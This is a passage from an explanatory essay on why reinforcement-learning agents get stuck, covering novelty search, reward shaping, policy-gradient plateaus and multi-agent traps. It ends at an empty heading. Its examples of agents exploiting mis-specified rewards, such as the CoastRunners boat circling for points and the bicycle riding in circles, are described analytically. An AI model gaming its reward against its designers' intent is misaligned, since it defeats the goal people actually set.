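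Novelty search also relied on its designers' knowledge that position is what matters in a maze. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of the outer walls, robots could earn novelty by wandering into the empty space outside, and the search solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, compared with 2 of 100 for the goal-driven search, which rewarded closeness to the goal. In another experiment, they measured novelty by the closeness score instead of the final position, so a robot earned novelty for reaching a distance from the goal that few others had reached. That version solved the ordinary hard map in 11 of 40 runs. It used the same information as the goal-driven search but did better because it rewarded unfamiliar scores instead of high ones.

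### A humanoid walks into a trap

In *Improving Exploration in Evolution Strategies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Conti, Madhavan and colleagues (2017) tested the same idea on much larger networks. They used a simulated humanoid with 17 motor commands and a network of about 167,000 parameters, and rewarded it for the distance it travelled forwards. A three-walled enclosure stood a short distance in front of the starting point. Walking straight ahead led the humanoid into the enclosure, so it had to walk around the walls to get past.

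Their training method, evolution strategies, comes closer to policy gradient training than NEAT does. At each step it makes n slightly altered copies of the network, runs them all and moves the parameters θ towards the copies that scored well:

change in θ = α × (1/(nσ)) × (sum over the copies of score × ε)

Here ε is the random change that produced the copy, σ sets the size of the changes and α is the step size. The sum estimates the gradient of the average return under small random changes to the parameters. This method randomises the network's parameters, whereas policy gradient methods randomise the agent's actions. Both depend on samples near the current policy, so sampling fails if none of the copies walks around the enclosure.

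With reward alone, the humanoid ended up in the enclosure in all ten runs. Conti and colleagues compared this with three versions that used novelty, again measured by final position. The first used only novelty, and the second weighted reward and novelty equally. The third started with only reward, shifted weight to novelty whenever the best score stopped improving, and shifted it back after a new best score.

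The table gives median scores, along with results for the Atari game Seaquest, in which the agent dives and shoots at fish. Going up for air means giving up points for a while, and the agent trained on reward alone never surfaced.

| What the search followed | Humanoid with trap | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 5.3 | 960 |
| Novelty only | 16.5 | 1,044.5 |
| Both equally | 31.2 | 2,329.7 |
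| Adaptive mixture | 37.1 | 960 |

In both tasks, novelty let the agent escape the local optimum, and reward improved its performance. With novelty alone, the humanoid avoided the trap but then made slow progress, and the Seaquest agent learned to surface but didn't get much better at shooting. The adaptive version failed on Seaquest because it changed the weights by only 0.05 every 50 generations in a run of 200. When Conti and colleagues let it change the weights every 10 generations, it did as well as the equal mixture.

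The comparison overstates the effect of novelty alone, because the versions with novelty also maintained several networks at once, five of them for the humanoid. Once some got stuck in the enclosure, the others were rewarded for exploring around it. Conti and colleagues left separating the two effects to later work.

The Seaquest trap also depended on the training method. An earlier team used evolution strategies with other settings and did not run into it, and the deep Q-network, which has no novelty bonus, scored 4,163. Surfacing means giving up points in the short run with any algorithm, but only some of them got stuck. Rewarding novelty did not help in Montezuma's Revenge, where all four versions scored 0, and it slowed the humanoid down when there was no trap to avoid.

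### Keeping the objective but splitting it up

*Objectives Are All You Need* (Boldi, Ding and Spector, 2023) argues that an evolutionary search can solve deceptive tasks without any reward for novelty if it divides the objective into parts. The paper responds to the idea, suggested by the title *Abandoning Objectives*, that the goal itself is the problem.

In Boldi and colleagues' version of the maze, a robot's reward at each step is how much closer it has moved to the goal. Over a whole episode, these rewards add up to the starting distance minus the final distance, which differs from the closeness score only by a constant. Instead of using this total, they divided the maze into areas, added up the rewards separately for each, and chose parents for the next generation by lexicase selection. For each parent, the program puts the areas in random order, keeps the robots with the best score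 in the first area, then keeps the best of those in the second, and so on.

Suppose one robot drives into a dead end and gains 30 points in the lower left of the maze. Another takes the correct route, losing 20 points in the lower left and gaining 10 in the upper right. Their totals are 30 and −10, so a search that uses totals drops the second robot. Lexicase selection considers the regions one at a time instead of computing totals, so the second robot survives whenever the upper right comes first in the order.

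Boldi and colleagues compared this with MAP-Elites, an algorithm that keeps the best robot found so far for each final position, much as Go-Explore keeps an archive of places. In ten runs each on the deceptive maze, the search with separate scores found the best solution faster. They also tried a chess puzzle in which a knight must visit all 64 squares exactly once. The puzzle is deceptive because a tour of 63 squares may have little in common with a complete one. Lexicase selection did better as they split the score into more parts, and it beat MAP-Elites with 16 or 64 parts.

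The reply makes a convincing case that a single total can hide evidence of progress that the individual rewards contain. But it supports objectives less strongly than its title suggests, because dividing the score by location uses the same knowledge about mazes as measuring novelty by location, and Boldi and colleagues chose lexicase selection partly because it tends to keep a population diverse. An ordinary policy gradient agent has no population of specialists to preserve and is still trained to raise one total.

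### The bicycle that rode in circles

Reward shaping means adding intermediate rewards to guide an agent towards the real goal. Developers use it in robotics and games, and some give language models partial credit for incomplete solutions. Researchers often cite an early attempt with a simulated bicycle as a warning.

In *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?*, Randløv (1998) reports that an agent learning to ride a bicycle, whose only reward signal was a penalty for falling over, had to fall about 500 times before it could balance. In the first 151 attempts of one run, its longest ride was 7 metres. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) then wanted the agent to ride to a particular place while balancing. The goal was a kilometre away, so rewarding the agent only for arriving would have led to a sampling failure.

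Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, collecting a reward on the half of each circle that led towards the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm acknowledge that "such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function", in a passage quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture on reward shaping, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

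Klassen reduces the problem to a row of four positions leading to a goal worth 100 points, where the agent loses 1 point for every move. To encourage the agent, we add 3 points for each move towards the goal. A move forwards now gains 2 points and a move back still loses 1, so going forwards and back gains 1 point. The agent can repeat this any number of times before going to the goal, and each repetition increases its return. If it has unlimited time, it does better by never reaching the goal.

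We can fix this by subtracting 3 points from the reward for each move back. A forward move still earns 2 points, but a move back now loses 4, so the round trip loses 2 points, as it did before we added any bonuses.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, the paper that Klassen's lecture explains, turned this repair into a theorem. The designer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential. For the bicycle, it could be minus the distance to the goal. The bonus for moving from s to the next situation s′ is then

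F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t. With γ = 1, the bonus is the change in potential. Ng and colleagues proved that the same policies are best with and without this bonus, whatever potential the designer chooses.

The proof rests on a sum in which nearly everything cancels. Over three steps, the discounted bonuses are

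[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials of s₁ and s₂ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. After T steps, the total is γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the task goes on indefinitely with γ below 1 and the potential stays within fixed limits, the first term shrinks to zero. If the task ends, the designer can set the potential of the final situation to zero. Either way, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends only on where the agent starts. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same constant, as Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026) put it in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, so the ranking of policies can't change.

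The same result holds for single actions. Let Q(s, a) be the return the agent can expect after taking action a in situation s and acting as well as possible afterwards. It satisfies

Q(s, a) = expected value of [ R + γ × (highest Q available in s′) ]

where R is the reward for the step. Now subtract Φ(s) from both sides, and inside the brackets add γΦ(s′) and take it away again:

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = expected value of [ R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ × (highest Q available in s′ − Φ(s′)) ]

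This is the original equation with the bonus added to the reward and Q − Φ in place of Q. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action does not change.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also gives a converse. Any other kind of change to the reward except multiplying all rewards by a positive number may make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer knows more about the task. The bicycle's one-sided bonus was one such change.

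### Why the guarantee does not free a stuck agent

The theorem concerns the best policy and doesn't guarantee that training will find it. The proof even gives a reason for pessimism. Shaping shifts every policy's return by the same constant, so any local optimum is still one afterwards. The exact policy gradient doesn't change either, because Φ(s) is the same for every action in s and cancels out of the advantages.

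Shaping may not help the agent with ten choices. Suppose we add a bonus of 0.2 for each "right", which is twice the penalty for the move. To keep the guarantee, we have to set the potential at the end of the episode to zero, which subtracts all the bonuses after the tenth choice. The average return is still 10p^10 − p, so an agent that starts at p = 0.5 and follows the exact slope still ends up doing nothing.

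If we let the agent keep the bonuses, its average return becomes 10p^10 + p, and the low-reward region disappears. But we lose the guarantee that the best policy stays the same. "Always right" is still the best policy here only because the agent can't collect the bonus without making progress, whereas in the bicycle task it could.

Potential-based shaping can still speed up learning, because many algorithms update their estimates of how good each action is after every step instead of waiting for the end of an episode, so an early bonus gives them information early. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for learners that store Q-values, the bonus leads to the same updates as adding the potential to the initial estimates and using no bonus. Good initial estimates can steer the agent towards actions it would otherwise have neglected, and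 bad ones can steer it away from them.

The ideal potential would be the highest return the agent can achieve from each situation. With it, good actions would have a value of zero, bad ones would immediately have a negative value, and the agent would hardly need to look ahead. But finding that potential amounts to solving the task, so designers have to use estimates. For an agent crossing a grid where moves succeed 80% of the time, Ng and colleagues estimated the number of moves remaining by dividing the number of squares to the goal by 0.8, and used the negative of that number as the potential.

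### The boat race and two different faults

In 2016 OpenAI described an agent it had trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players understand that the goal is to finish the race, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players did on average.

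The boat and the robot in the dead end both follow their reward and end up somewhere their designers did not want, and people sometimes describe them as the same kind of failure. To tell them apart, one can ask how much the intended behaviour would have earned under the reward used in training.

| Case | Behaviour the agent settled on | Would the intended behaviour have earned more? | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
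| Hard maze | stopping in a dead end | yes | local optimum |
| Humanoid with trap | walking into the enclosure | yes | local optimum |
| Seaquest | never surfacing for air | yes | local optimum for some training methods |
| Bicycle | riding in circles | probably not | mis-specified reward |
| Boat race | circling for targets | no | mis-specified reward |

A better search can help the robot in the dead end, because it would have scored more by reaching the goal. The boat, however, scored more by circling in the lagoon than it would have by finishing the course, though circling may not have been the best way to score. Even if OpenAI had shown the agent a perfect race, further training on the same points would have led it back towards the lagoon, so the remedy is to change the reward.

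The bicycle case is less clear because it depends on how large the reward for reaching the goal was and how long the agent could keep circling. But each circle earned the agent reward, and Randløv and Alstrøm themselves attributed the behaviour to the reward.

The maze and humanoid experiments bear on the claim that reward-driven training can't cross low-reward regions, though neither used policy gradient training. The bicycle and boat examples are not evidence for it, because those agents weren't failing to reach a higher-reward behaviour beyond such a region. If anything, training found an unexpected way to get more reward.

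### Robots that stand still to be safe

In *Goal Achievement Guided Exploitation*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common policy gradient method that limits how much the policy can change in one update. The tasks included a cartwheel and a tightrope walk for a humanoid, and a balance beam for a four-legged robot. The robots received a reward at every step, which combined the goal, such as moving forwards, with extra terms for staying upright or saving energy.

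PPO with its standard settings failed on all five tasks. The robots first improved on the easy parts of the reward, and their policies quickly became less random as they did. On the balance beam, the robot learned to steady itself and then stopped exploring, although moving forwards would have earned more reward. Yan and colleagues then searched for the best weight on an entropy bonus, a standard term in the training objective that rewards the policy for staying random. Tuning this weight helped considerably on four tasks but made no noticeable difference on the balance beam.

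The tightrope results come closest to showing a low-reward region directly. In a version where each joint had 11 possible settings, Yan and colleagues compared the two best entropy weights, with five runs each. With the smaller weight, three of the five robots stood still, which saved energy and produced high returns. With the larger weight, all five learned to move, but they moved unsteadily, used too much energy and got lower returns than the robots that stood still. Robots trained with a new method walked well and got the highest returns. This is the pattern one would expect if most paths from standing still to walking well pass through clumsy walking, though it does not prove that all of them do.

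The new method leaves the reward alone and stops the policy from becoming too certain too early. For robots with continuous joint commands, it sets a minimum for the standard deviation of the commands:

minimum = σ₀ × (1 − g)

Here g is the share of the maximum goal reward that the agent currently earns. With σ₀ = 0.5 and commands between −1 and 1, a robot that earns no goal reward has to vary its commands with a standard deviation of at least 0.5. When it earns 80% of the maximum, the minimum standard deviation falls to 0.1. With this setting, PPO solved all five tasks without an entropy bonus.

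This result counts against the strong form of the claim, because a policy gradient agent got past a region where ordinary training stalled on the same reward. But the designers also gave it help from outside the reward, by separating the goal from the extra terms and giving the algorithm the value of full success. When Yan and colleagues replaced this knowledge with an estimate based on the total return, and set the estimate at a quarter or less of what the best ordinary PPO agent earned, training failed on four of the five tasks because the robots were allowed to settle down too soon. The forced randomness may also have made standing still less attractive, since a robot with constantly jerking joints can't easily balance in one place.

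Random network distillation, a novelty bonus that had helped so much on Montezuma's Revenge, did not solve these tasks. Yan and colleagues found that it kept the policies random for longer but in some cases made performance worse. They suggest that most new situations for a humanoid are new ways of falling over. In Lehman and Stanley's maze, by contrast, the walls limited the number of new places to go.

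Small changes to the extra rewards also had large effects. The reward in the dribbling task includes a penalty for large joint movements. Tuned PPO scored about nine times as high with a penalty weight of 0.01 as with a weight of 0.04, even when Yan and colleagues left the penalty out of the score. The penalty probably lowered the reward for early, clumsy attempts, though it did not much change what good dribbling looked like. Standard methods don't always get stuck on such tasks, however. With a different learning algorithm, the minimum on randomness clearly raised final returns on only three of 12 other humanoid tasks.

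In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025) trained agents to adjust the population size of an evolutionary algorithm that tries to match a hidden string of n bits. Theory already gives a good population size, √(n/(n − f)) when f bits are right. For 100 bits, this grows from 1 at the start to 10 when one bit is still wrong. PPO did not find an effective policy even after an automated search over its settings, although the search made training more stable. A variant of the deep Q-network performed about as well as the theoretical rule once Nguyen and colleagues added an adjustable constant to the rewards to make it explore more. They conclude that PPO struggles to escape local optima here, but they also found that its estimates were very noisy when episodes differed greatly in length, so a local optimum may be only part of the explanation.

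## Plateaus and true local optima in policy-gradient training

In small enough problems, researchers can compute the exact gradient and prove whether a stalled agent is at a local optimum or on a plateau. Their results show that an agent can stay on a plateau for millions of steps with no local optimum nearby. True local optima also exist, but they depend on where episodes start and which policies the agent can express, as well as on the reward.

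### The gradient for a single choice

Suppose the agent makes one choice per episode and each action a earns a fixed reward r(a). The policy is usually a softmax, which gives every action a score θ(a) and turns the scores into probabilities:

π(a) = e^θ(a) / (sum of e^θ(b) over all actions b)

The average reward J is the sum of π(b) × r(b) over all actions. Raising θ(a) slightly increases π(a) in proportion to π(a)(1 − π(a)), and it lowers the probability of every other action b in proportion to π(a)π(b). Multiplying these changes by the rewards and adding them up gives the slope of J:

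slope of J with respect to θ(a) = π(a) × (r(a) − J)

Training raises an action's score at a rate equal to the action's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. The score of a rare action therefore rises slowly however good the action is, even when the gradient is exact.

Now let the rewards be 1, 0.8 and 0, and suppose the policy chooses the 0.8 action almost every time. Call the probability of the best action p, and assume for now that the zero-reward action is too rare to matter. The average reward is then 0.8 + 0.2p. The best action's score rises at a rate of about 0.2p, while the 0.8 action, now slightly below average, loses score at about the same rate. The difference between the two scores changes at 0.4p, and while p is small this gives

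dp/dt ≈ 0.4p²

So 1/p falls at a steady rate of 0.4. If p starts at p₀, escape takes about 2.5/p₀ units of time, where one unit is one update with a step size of 1. That is 250 units if p₀ is 0.01 and 2.5 million if it is one in a million. p takes half of this time just to double. In the second case, the average reward rises only from 0.8000002 to 0.8000004 over the first 1.25 million units, and the learning curve would look as if training had finished. But the average reward rises all the way from 0.8 to 1, so there is no low-reward region to cross.

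The best action can also become less likely at first if the zero-reward action is more common. The zero-reward action lowers the average reward below 0.8, so the 0.8 action earns more than average, and its score rises quickly because the agent chooses it so often. A result in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) implies that the best action's probability, p, grows in this example only while it is at least twice the probability of the zero-reward action.

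A small difference in the starting policy can greatly change how long policy-gradient training takes. In one demonstration, three actions had rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1, and two starting policies each chose the worst action 94% of the time. The first policy chose the best action 5% of the time and the second-best 1%, and it was close to the best policy after 100 steps. The second policy had those two percentages swapped. Training first moved it towards the second-best action and took more than 7,000 steps to move it away from that action.

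Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax*, named this pull towards a mediocre action the softmax gravity well. As Dou, Bao and colleagues (2023) restate the result in *Demystify the Gravity Well in the Optimization Landscape (Student Abstract)*, training from some starting policies takes at least C/(Δ × p₀) steps to escape. Here C is a positive constant and Δ is the best action's advantage in reward over the others. The 2.5/p₀ in the example has this form, with Δ = 0.2 and C = 0.5.

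### What the convergence theorems guarantee

With many situations instead of one, the agent's choices affect what it meets next, and it is less obvious that training will find the best policy. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) proved in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* that it does if the policy is tabular, the gradient is exact, the starting positions of the episodes cover every situation, and the step size is small. A tabular policy stores a separate score for every action in every situation. The step size must be at most (1 − γ)³/8, where γ is the discount factor, according to *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023).

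This theorem promises success only in the limit and gives no speed. Mei and colleagues supplied one. For a single choice with rewards between 0 and 1 and a step size of 0.4, the shortfall from the best reward after t steps is at most

5 / (c² × t)

where c is the lowest probability that the best action has had so far. They proved a similar bound for many situations. The bound can be very loose. If c is 0.01, it guarantees a shortfall below 0.1 only after 500,000 steps, while the agent in the example above gets there in about 680. But it does identify what controls the speed. If all K actions start out equally likely, c never falls below 1/K in the single-choice problem, and training is reasonably fast.

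An even start gives no such protection when there are many situations. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, constructed a problem with at most three actions per situation. They gave the agent an exact gradient, starting positions spread evenly over all |S| situations and a policy that began with equal probabilities. Training still needed at least

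(c₁/η) × |S|^(2^(c₂/(1 − γ)))

steps to bring the average shortfall down to 0.07, where η is the step size and c₁ and c₂ are constants.

The construction is a chain of key situations in which the agent learns the later ones only after the earlier ones. If the first two each take T steps, the third takes about T^1.5, and the exponent grows by a factor of 1.5 with every second situation after that. With T = 1,000, the third takes about 32,000 steps, the fifth 5.6 million, and the seventh 13 billion. Before the agent starts learning a situation, the probability of the best action there can shrink, which leaves the agent with a deeper gravity well to escape.

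The result concerns the worst case. It requires γ above 0.96 and at least a constant times (1 − γ)^−6 states, a factor that is already about 244 million at γ = 0.96. Li and colleagues do not suggest that ordinary tasks resemble this case.

They also point out that a different update avoids the problem. The natural policy gradient rescales each update to cancel the factor π(a), so in the single-choice problem every score changes at the rate r(a) − J. Agarwal and colleagues proved that with exact gradients this method comes within ε of the best return in at most 2/((1 − γ)²ε) steps, however many situations and actions there are. For the rewards 1, 0.8 and 0, the difference is enormous:

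| Starting probability of the best action | Plain gradient | Natural gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 250 | 23 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 25,000 | 46 |
| 1 in a million | 2.5 million | 69 |

PPO builds on the same idea, which may partly explain its popularity. But the times in the table assume that the training program has access to the reward of an action that the agent almost never takes.

### Where episodes start

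Most tasks in this field violate the condition about starting positions, which is easy to overlook. In the ten-choice problem, if the agent has a separate probability for each choice and every episode begins at the first one, never choosing "right" is still a true local optimum, because any single "right" reduces the return by 0.1 and brings no reward. If some episodes instead begin at the tenth choice, with nine "rights" already made, one more "right" earns 9.9. The agent learns to choose it, and "right" then becomes worth learning at the ninth choice too. Go-Explore's training phase supplied this kind of coverage by starting the agent near the end of a known route.

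*Policy Gradient with Tree Search* (Koren, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) studies two small problems of this sort. In the first, called the ladder, the agent has to keep moving right through five positions to earn a reward of 1, and its initial policy always moves left. Training from the bottom of the ladder never improves the policy, because changing the choice at any one position earns nothing. This is better described as a plateau with zero slope than as a local maximum, the paper's term, because no small change makes the policy worse either.

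Their second problem, the tightrope, includes a penalty. At the first position, going left keeps the agent in place and going right moves it onto the rope. On the rope, going right again earns a reward of 1 and going left earns a reward of -10. Stepping onto the rope has a positive expected reward only if the agent then goes right more than 10 times in 11. An agent that starts at the first position and always goes left stays there.

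When Koren and colleagues spread the starting positions evenly, ordinary policy gradient training solved the tightrope without any drop in return. The low-reward region was still there, but training avoided it. The policy first learned to go right on the rope, and it kept avoiding the rope from the first position until stepping onto it was safe.

They compared ordinary training with a method that judges each action by looking several steps ahead and assuming the best choices along the way. The lookahead method stepped onto the rope immediately. Its return fell for a few updates because the agent kept falling off, then rose to the maximum much sooner than with ordinary training. This is a clear example of an algorithm crossing a low-reward region using only the task reward. It does not follow the gradient of the current return, and it needs a model of the environment to look ahead.

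### Committing to the wrong action

All these theorems assume exact gradients. With sampled gradients, an agent can settle on a suboptimal action even in a problem that has no local optimum.

Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, showed this with two actions that always earn 1 and 0. They used a sampled version of the natural policy gradient, which changes the score of the chosen action by

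step size × (reward − b) / π(a)

Here b is a baseline, a reference value that developers subtract from the reward to reduce noise. With b = −1, the worthless action counts as a success, since 0 − (−1) = 1, so it becomes more likely every time the agent picks it. Chung and colleagues ran 100 trials of 200 steps at each of three step sizes. The agent ended up on the worse action in 5% of trials at the smallest step size, 14% at the middle one and 22% at the largest.

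They also proved that with any fixed negative baseline, the agent has a positive chance of choosing the worse action forever. For example, an agent that starts with a 27% chance of choosing the better action, and uses b = −1 and a step size of 0.5, has about a 48% chance of never trying it.

Whether the agent can get stuck on one action depends on how fast its policy becomes certain. If the agent keeps picking the same action and its chance of picking another at step t falls like 1/t, these chances add up to infinity, so it will eventually try something else. If they fall like 1/t² or faster, their sum is finite, and the agent may never try another action. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) measures this speed with the committal rate, the largest power α for which the chance of picking another action shrinks at least as fast as 1/t^α.

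Plain policy gradient has a rate of 1 in this situation because its updates shrink as the policy becomes certain. Natural policy gradient divides by π(a) instead, and its chance of picking another action falls exponentially. With exact gradients, it escapes from a bad policy far faster than plain policy gradient, but with samples and a poor baseline it can get stuck. Chung and colleagues proved that plain policy gradient converges on the two-action problem, though convergence can take a very long time.

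A better baseline can keep an agent from settling on a suboptimal action. In a problem with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, Chung and colleagues started the agent with less than a 1% chance of choosing the best action. Some runs with the noise-minimising baseline settled on the 0.7 action, because that baseline can lie below 0.7. Runs that used the policy's average reward as the baseline reached the best action. *The Role of Baselines* proves that this choice can guarantee that the sampled natural gradient converges to the best policy when rewards are fixed. Another remedy is to make the agent sample every action often enough, even those its policy makes unlikely.

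### Policies that cannot tell situations apart

A tabular policy can change its behavior in one state without changing it in others. Many other policies can't, so they can have true local optima even when episodes start in every state and the gradient is exact.

DeWeese and Qu (2026), in *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes*, use an example with two positions, left and right. Staying on the left costs 1 per step, staying on the right costs nothing, and switching sides costs 2. The policy has to use the same probability θ of choosing "right" in both positions. Episodes begin on the left 60% of the time, and γ is 0.8. The average total cost, which the agent should minimise, works out to

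5.4 + 7.8θ − 12θ²

Always choosing "left" has a cost of 5.4, and always choosing "right" has a cost of 1.2. But the cost rises to about 6.7 at θ = 0.325 and doesn't fall below 5.4 again until θ exceeds 0.65. An agent that starts with θ below 0.325 and follows the exact gradient ends up always going left.

If the agent could treat the two positions separately, it would first learn to stay on the right when it started there. Moving right from the left side would then become worthwhile, and the trap would disappear. The shared probability prevents this first step because any increase in θ also makes the agent leave the left side more often, and it usually comes straight back.

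DeWeese and Qu attribute the failure to the gradient, which near θ = 0 reflects only the effect of choosing "right" once. The probability of choosing "right" twice is proportional to θ², so it contributes almost nothing to the slope. From the left side, one "right" followed by "left" forever has a cost of 6.8, compared with 5 for staying put. It takes four "rights" in a row to bring the cost below 5. Their remedy is to pick a fixed policy at random and follow it for k steps before picking again, so that the gradient includes the effect of k consecutive choices. They prove that training then comes close to the best fixed policy, with an error that shrinks exponentially as k grows.

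Policies of this kind are common. A robot with a limited camera must act the same way in situations that look the same to it. Neural networks can usually tell situations apart, but they use shared parameters for all of them, so an update for one situation changes behaviour in others. The tabular theorems don't cover such policies, and neither this example nor the theorems show how often large networks encounter such traps.

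Some points with zero gradient, however, are easy to escape. *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that can't observe the relevant part of its environment and has a gradient of exactly zero when it chooses "left" half the time. Its average reward there is 2/3, and it would get 10/13 by choosing "left" a quarter of the time. No other probability of choosing "left" gives a lower average reward than 2/3, so after even a slight change in either direction, following the gradient would improve the policy.

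### Agents that have to change together

Zhang and colleagues also give a very simple true local optimum, for two agents that share a reward. Each chooses a or b. They earn 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b and nothing if they differ. If the first agent chooses a with probability p and the second with probability q, their average reward is

2pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

When both agents always choose b, they earn 1, and either agent would earn less by trying a alone. The gradient pushes both back towards b as long as p and q are below 1/3. Every path from always choosing b to the best policy crosses the line p + q = 2/3, where the average reward is at most 2/3, so the reward must fall by at least 1/3 along the way.

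A single controller that chose for both agents would avoid this problem because it could shift probability directly from "both b" to "both a", and its average reward would rise steadily from 1 to 2. The rewards are identical in the two cases, so the low-reward region comes entirely from requiring the agents to choose independently. The outcome also depends on where the agents start. If they start at p = q = 0.5, both have a positive slope and go to the better solution.

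In a larger game, researchers can set the depth of the region themselves. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a predator-prey task in which eight agents hunt prey and each capture requires at least two of them. An agent that attempts a capture alone receives a penalty, which Tao and colleagues set to 0, 2 or 5.

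Suppose two agents stand next to the prey, each tries to capture it with probability c, and a joint capture earns 10 points. With a penalty of k for a lone attempt, the average reward is 10c² − 2kc(1 − c).

| Penalty k | Trying is worse than not trying when c is below | Lowest average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | 0 |
| 2 | 29% | −0.29 |
| 5 | 50% | −1.25 |

With no penalty, all the methods in the experiment learned to hunt. As the penalty grew, the existing methods learned to avoid capturing altogether, and their return fell to about zero, although one of them, WQMIX, failed only at the larger penalty. Because only the penalty changed between versions, this is unusually direct evidence that a low-reward region can stop learning.

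This comparison is less direct evidence about policy gradients because its methods learn to estimate the value of actions. Most of them must also build the value of a joint action from separate values for each agent, and that restriction causes some of the trouble by itself.

Tao and colleagues' own method did best even with a penalty of 5. It first settles on a joint action, then subtracts that action's estimated payoff from all the others and replaces negative results with zero. In one of their examples, the best payoff of 8 is surrounded by payoffs of −12, and the method first settles on a joint action worth 5. After the subtraction, the 8 becomes a 3 and everything else becomes 0, so the best action is easy to find. This removes the low-reward region using only the task's own reward.

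### Learning one thing at a time

Some training runs hit a series of plateaus, so the return rises in steps. Schaul and colleagues attribute many of these plateaus to ray interference. This occurs only if the agent learns faster at things it already does well, as it does when it learns from its own attempts, and if improving at one part of the task makes it worse at another, as can happen when both parts share a network.

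A simplified example shows how the conditions combine. Suppose an agent succeeds at one task 10% of the time and at another 1% of the time. The learning signals, u(1 − u) for a success rate u, are 0.09 and about 0.01. Suppose also that half of each task's signal is subtracted from the other's. The net push is then about +0.085 on the first task and −0.035 on the second, so the agent gets worse at the second task while it improves at the first. As its success rate on the first task approaches 100%, that task's signal fades and the second task can recover, but from a lower success rate than it started with. Meanwhile, the total return stays close to one success out of two.

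An agent in this position is near a saddle point. In this example, it has a path to higher average return along which the return never falls, so no low-reward region separates the two steps. The delay would be much shorter if either condition were removed. A teacher who supplied correct answers would give the strongest signal on the task the agent performs worst, and separate networks would stop the first task from interfering with the second.

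Stepwise learning curves can also have other causes. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to find cheese in a grid. In about a third of the episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the others it could be anywhere. The agent first learned to move up or left at random, then to head for the top-left region, passing through the cheese on the way if possible, and finally to go straight to the cheese wherever it was.

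Elliott and colleagues attribute the steps to a trade-off between performance and simplicity, in which training moves from simple, mediocre policies to complex, better ones. Their estimate of the policy's complexity rose sharply at the same times as its performance. But their theory describes an idealised form of learning, and they say its exact relation to gradient training is still an open question. The stepped curve alone would fit either explanation.

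### What an entropy bonus changes

Bolland and colleagues distinguish two effects of entropy bonuses. A bonus changes both the shape of the objective and the gradient estimates that the agent gets from its samples.

The first effect can remove a local optimum, but it also moves the best policy. Bolland and colleagues illustrate this with a car that starts on the higher of two valley floors, separated by a hill, and earns more the lower it is. Staying there is a local optimum of the return. They added a bonus for visiting many different positions, and with a weight of 0.1 the objective had a single peak, whose return was within 1 of the best possible. Larger weights moved the peak too far from the best policy. A bonus for variety in positions is much harder to compute than the usual bonus for variety in actions.

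The usual entropy bonus involves the same trade-off in the coordination game. Zhang and colleagues prove that when several agents learn separately, a strong enough bonus can restore convergence to the global optimum of the objective that includes it. For the two agents choosing a or b, with entropy in natural logarithms, a weight just above 0.75 is enough to leave a single peak. Both agents then choose a about 91% of the time and earn about 1.66 instead of 2. If the developers then switched the bonus off, ordinary training would lead both agents to always choose a, since their probabilities of choosing it are already well above the 1/3 threshold.

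An entropy bonus, which rewards random actions, cannot remove every trap. In the ten-choice problem, the bonus pulls p towards 0.5. Entropy is at its maximum there, so the bonus has no slope at that point and the total slope is −0.80 whatever the bonus's weight. An agent that starts at 0.5 and follows the exact gradient therefore still lowers p, although a strong bonus stops p from falling far.

An entropy bonus can also shorten a plateau. With rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0 and a starting probability of one in a million for the best action, a bonus weight of 0.1 cuts the escape time from 2.5 million units to roughly 340,000. The policy then settles at about 88% on the best action unless developers later reduce the bonus. Mei and colleagues proved that, with exact gradients, the policy finally converges exponentially fast with the bonus, while without it the shortfall shrinks no faster than 1/t.

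The second effect matters in a sampling failure because the entropy term depends only on the policy's probabilities, so it still pushes the policy to try other actions. In the ten-choice problem, a strong bonus keeps p near 0.5, so the agent still wins about one episode in a thousand and could have a lucky run of wins. But as Mei and colleagues note, the bonus ignores what the agent has yet to learn. It encourages random actions equally in familiar and unfamiliar states, so it is a poor substitute for a search for something new.

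### What this means for the strong form of the claim

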